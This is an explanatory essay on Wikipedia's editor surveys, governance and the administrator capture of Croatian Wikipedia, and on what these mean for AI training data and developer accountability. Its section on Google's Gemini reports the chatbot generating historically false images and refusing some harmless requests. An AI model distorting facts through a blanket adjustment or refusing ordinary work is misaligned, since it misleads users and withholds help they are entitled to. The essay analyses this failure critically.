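All these surveys depend on people choosing to answer. In 2008 the Foundation put a notice on every Wikipedia page, and about 0.4% of visitors responded. Russian speakers made up 24.3% of the respondents, although Russian Wikipedia had 2.5% of the readers.

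Hill and Shaw could correct part of the 2008 result because the survey also included readers. Women were 39.9% of the US adult readers who answered, but 49.0% in a representative phone survey by the Pew Research Center a few weeks later, so women were less likely to respond. Hill and Shaw estimated how likely each kind of reader was to answer, based on age, education, gender and other characteristics, and gave more weight to the kinds of people less likely to do so. This raised women's share of US editors from 17.8% to 22.7%. Correcting for gender alone would raise it to about 24%. The method assumes that the editors who responded were unusual in the same ways as the readers who responded, which nobody can check.

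Later surveys asked only editors, so the same correction isn't possible. The fair comparison is therefore between the uncorrected figures, 12.7% in 2008 and 14% in 2024. Even that is rough, because the 2008 survey included people who had stopped editing. Wiki Education also gives 18% as the peak for the United States, which is hard to reconcile with 22% for Northern America in 2021. Bayer (2024) points out in *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users* that the Foundation doesn't publish the survey data, so outsiders can't look into such discrepancies. A Foundation employee replied that someone could combine the answers with public editing records to identify people. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights 2026* plan changes the survey software and how editors opt in, so the next figure may not be comparable either.

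Differences of a point or two mean little, so the safest reading is that the editor base stayed much the same while the content improved. A few committed volunteers can improve the content, as Women in Red has shown. Some of the new text comes from people a survey of active editors probably misses, such as students who write one article for a course. In 2024, 58% of the participants in Wiki Education's programmes were women, and 14.9% were Black, compared with 3% of US editors.

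Biographies are an easy case, because once a list of missing women chemists exists, a man can work through it as well as a woman can. Missing perspectives are harder to list, and Wiki Education argues that people with lived or studied expertise are the ones who notice them. Its examples, which include articles on Indigenous science and perinatal bereavement, make this plausible, but nobody has compared what different groups of editors notice. Women may also be less likely to stay and argue for a change. StoryData's *Wiki... Women?* describes interviews in which women who edited Spanish Wikipedia named the fear of being questioned as one barrier.

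### How editors settle a dispute

An editor who thinks that an article neglects something can add it immediately. If someone else removes the addition, the two are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), Britta Gustafson, an editor since 2001, recommends citing the best sources, naming the relevant rule, staying calm, and taking the dispute to the next forum only when the last one has failed. The most important rule is often "due weight", which requires an article to cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Editors who disagree about weight therefore look for more and better sources.

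Policy questions usually go to a Request for Comment, an open discussion in which editors debate a proposal and say whether they support it. On English Wikipedia, an experienced editor then reads the discussion and judges whether there is a consensus. In an essay in The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026), the Dutch editor Lodewijk writes that 150 participants count as a meaningful turnout on English Wikipedia and 50 on Dutch. Newcomers have to read a great deal before they can contribute, and many policies have hardly changed since the early 2000s. On a small wiki, the problem is that few people respond, and one stubborn regular can block a proposal because nobody is there to outlast them.

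With such low turnout, an organised group could easily swing the result. Wikipedia therefore prohibits canvassing, or selectively inviting people who will take one side. In June 2026 editors banned Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger after accusing him of canvassing his 90,000 followers on X in support of a proposed "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity". One in 600 of those followers would be enough to match the usual 150 participants in a discussion. The editor who closed the case also found that editors agreed Sanger was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia". Sanger denies canvassing and calls the process a "kangaroo court" (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*).

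The ban was about Sanger's conduct, so it isn't evidence for or against the complaint about bias. It does show a drawback of the canvassing rule. Most people who believe Wikipedia neglects them aren't editors, and the rule keeps supporters from bringing them in to settle an argument. Edit-a-thons avoid the problem because they recruit outsiders to write articles, and other editors can judge each article by its sources.

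### How a few administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia

This system depends on enough independent people to hear objections. Croatian Wikipedia lacked them from at least 2011 to 2020. A small group of administrators controlled it, introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses 15 interviews, mostly with editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, to study how this happened.

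The article on Jasenovac shows the effect on content. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the low death tolls claimed by known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. A developer who collected Croatian Wikipedia as training data in those years would have included that version.

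The Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 report on Croatian Wikipedia, which Kharazian and colleagues quote, found "systemic, deeply-rooted bias and disinformation" and called what had happened "project capture". It partly blamed the creation of separate editions for national variants of what many linguists consider one language. Kharazian and colleagues reply that the Serbian and Bosnian editions came from the same split and were not captured. Small size doesn't explain the difference either, because Croatian Wikipedia had about 181 active editors a month and Bosnian Wikipedia had only 44.

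They propose that three conditions came together:

- The edition was worth capturing, because it had many readers and a nationalist message could appeal to them. This was also true of Serbian Wikipedia.
- Its early leaders were closed to newcomers. One of the founders of Serbian Wikipedia gave administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and after two months the right to appoint others. On Croatian Wikipedia, one person was for a time practically the only active user with the power to appoint administrators.
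- It ran on personal loyalty instead of formal procedures. The leading group settled its positions in private chats and then presented them as agreed.

The group also controlled the people who could have exposed it. "Checkusers" can see technical data that shows whether one person is running several accounts. According to a volunteer who has dealt with such cases across Wikipedia, one of the administrators installed two friendly checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data. Two editions are too few to prove the explanation, and the interviewees already knew how events had turned out. Still, the comparison with the Serbian edition makes the explanation more convincing than an account of the failure alone would.

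Editors had complained for years on Meta-Wiki, a site shared by all the Wikimedia projects. Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that the capture of the Croatian edition ended when volunteers removed many of its administrators, and the leading one was banned from every Wikimedia project in November 2020 after a discussion outside that edition. The objectors needed a place to appeal that the administrators didn't control.

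### Whether balancing is itself a bias

Some critics object to deliberate correction however well it is run. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, adjustments made for diversity count as distortions of the truth. Sanger, who is often grouped with these critics, proposed a different kind of balancing, which he told Bandler would keep Wikipedia from being biased against "currently disfavoured views and groups".

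The objection is a good one because an encyclopedia is supposed to report what the evidence supports, and a target share decides part of the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence. Somebody must also choose which groups get a target, and people with different politics would choose differently. The Signpost (2025) notes that at least 15 groups work on Wikipedia's gender gap but seldom say what share of biographies should be about women, beyond an implied 50%. Since women had little access to prominent positions for most of history, editors could reach 50% only by covering women more fully than equally prominent men, or by leaving out many men.

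The existing selection isn't neutral either. Wikipedia editors nominate women's biographies for deletion at a higher rate than men's of the same age, and the filter used to select GPT-3's training data favoured school newspapers from wealthier areas. Such choices affect a model even if its developer does nothing about them.

Both arguments are partly right, and deciding between them depends mostly on the choice of baseline. The due-weight rule measures coverage against reliable sources, while a 50% target measures it against the population. An editor can use a census of professors to find a qualified biologist who has no article, then write one from good sources without making any other article less accurate. The objection is much stronger when a correction changes an answer that was already right, as happened when the Croatian edition "balanced" historians with deniers.

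A developer who hands the judgement to a model would still have to choose whose idea of neutrality to train it towards. *Seeing Like an AI*, a study reviewed by The Signpost, gave models Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asked them to pick out biased edits. They were right 64% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%, and some models flagged bias too often while others missed it. When they rewrote biased passages, they removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed but also made many changes the editors hadn't. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But a newer model won't settle whose judgement of neutrality to follow, because 70% of the time ordinary readers considered the model's version more neutral than the editors'.

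### Gemini's pictures of people

Google provided the best-known example of overcorrection in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot began generating images of people. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for popes and America's founders produced similar errors. Google stopped the feature about three weeks after launching it and restored it for some paying users that August.

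Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may want a range. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

A little arithmetic shows why one adjustment can help and harm at the same time. Let $t$ be a group's true share in the setting that the user asks for, $d$ the share that the model shows by default and $q$ the share after the adjustment. The adjustment makes the pictures more accurate only if

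$$|q - t| < |d - t|.$$

Suppose women are 45% of a country's doctors, the model draws doctors as women 15% of the time, and the adjustment raises this to 50%. The error falls from 30 points to 5. But the US Senate had no women in 1800, so if the model already drew none, the same adjustment would create an error of 50 points. Any single target will be wrong for some requests because the true share depends on what the user asks for.

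Google's correction did produce falsehoods, as the critics said, but the uncorrected model could also misrepresent the world, as was argued in reply. Google's mistake was to apply the same target to every request instead of setting a baseline for each kind. Adding documents about neglected people is less risky, because each document contains claims that someone can check. It can still go wrong if the developer then trains the model to mention those people whether or not they are relevant.

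Google also found out quickly because anyone could see that the pictures were wrong and post them online. A developer can't count on a similar outcry over a wrong answer about a Rwandan minister.

### Who makes the choices for a model

Ziems and colleagues divide the people involved in a model into groups with very different amounts of power. Developers choose the data, the filters and the tests. Annotators write or rank examples, often for an outside company, but a project manager or client usually decides which values their instructions favour. Most of the training text comes from people who never agreed to its use and may not know about it. Users can adjust how a finished model responds to them but have little influence over how it is made.

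Data suppliers also choose what to include. Common Crawl can't collect the whole web, so it gives priority to sites that are well connected by links, as Baack (2024) describes in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. A local Rwandan newspaper that few other sites link to may therefore be missing from the data before any developer filters it.

Some communities have responded by making datasets themselves. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach of Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers working on African languages. Speakers without formal training in the field helped collect and judge translations, and the network produced test results for more than 30 languages. Aya, a project led by the research arm of the company Cohere, followed in 2024. About 3,000 people took part, and speakers of 65 languages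 wrote or corrected some 204,000 examples for fine-tuning. Many people contributed only one or two examples, and some languages had very few contributors. The data for those languages can have the same weakness that led to the closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia, which depended on one or two people.

The more recent projects mostly collect speech. African Next Voices, which released its data in 2025, recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Google released WAXAL, which covers 21 African languages, in 2026, and the African institutions that collected the recordings kept ownership of them. Both projects should help models understand more people, but neither set out to document missing subjects, so a model could learn to interpret a question in a new language and still lack the information to answer it.

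Communities can also set conditions on the use of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, uses a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which benefits from the recordings should go back to the people they came from. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which lawyers at the University of Pretoria helped develop, has easier terms for users in developing countries and benefit-sharing terms for others. These licences give a community something to bargain with, which Wikipedia's editors lack because their licence lets any company reuse the text. But a developer that won't accept the terms may leave the language out, and a community can't enforce a licence against a company if it can't tell what the company trained on.

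### Tracing answers and disclosing sources

For a few open models, anyone can now search the training text directly. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI described in 2025, works in four steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training text.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, since common phrases match millions of documents.
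3. Retrieve documents that contain them.
4. Show first the documents most similar to the whole answer.

The tool searches trillions of tokens of training data in seconds for text that matches a model's answer. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and the tool misses documents that state the same fact in other words. It is still useful for coverage gaps, because a developer can search its index to check whether any document mentions a minister together with the office they held, which they can't tell from the model's answers alone.

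The makers of closed models disclose much less. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. On the official form, they must list the main datasets and the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected, though small companies can give a shorter list. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a general description of the datasets.

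Under these rules, a newspaper publisher can find out whether a developer used its site heavily. The rules are much less useful for finding gaps, because text on neglected subjects tends to come from small sites outside the top 10%. Neither rule requires a developer to say which pages its filters removed.

### Checks a developer could adopt

Several of Wikipedia's checks would work for training data, at very different costs:

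| On Wikipedia | For a developer | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion log | A searchable record of the web pages each filter removed | Spammers could use it to get past the filter |
| Talk pages | A public form for reporting missing subjects, with a reply to each report | Staff who know the subjects and languages |
| Citations | A search tool that links answers to training text | A very large index, and more exposure to copyright claims |
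| Tests of editors' rules | Tests written by the communities concerned | Paying the writers, and keeping the questions out of the training data |
| Appeal outside the edition | Independent reviewers who can order a re-examination | Slower releases, and sharing confidential data |

The filter record costs the least to store. At 50 bytes per page, a record of 10 billion pages takes up half a terabyte, which fits on a laptop. The developer could limit abuse by letting people look up only their own sites. An index for tracing is bigger. The method behind OLMoTrace needs about 7 bytes per token, or about 70 terabytes for a collection of 10 trillion tokens. A large developer can easily afford that, so legal risk is probably the greater obstacle.

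Answering reports costs more because people have to do it. If a form brought in 1,000 reports a week and each took half an hour, the developer would need about 13 full-time staff, including some who could read languages such as Kinyarwanda. Organised groups would also flood the form, so the staff would have to judge each report by its sources rather than by how many people had sent it.

Tests written by a community make good use of outsiders' limited time, because a developer can run the same questions on every new model. Johnson and colleagues call for tests based on what Wikipedia's editors need, because most existing ones reflect what readers want. One early example, FreshWiki, uses good articles written mostly after a cutoff date and checks whether the article a model writes is faithful to the sources it cites. A group of Rwandan historians could write a similar test for their subject,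 including questions that no Wikipedia article answers.

Independent review demands the most from a developer because it means giving up some control. It is also the check that the Croatian case most clearly supports, since complaints achieved little while the people they were about decided them. Reviewers would need fixed terms and access to the filter records, and outside bodies such as universities or language organisations should appoint them. Croatian Wikipedia had checkusers throughout its last captured years, but the administrators had chosen the people who were supposed to check them.
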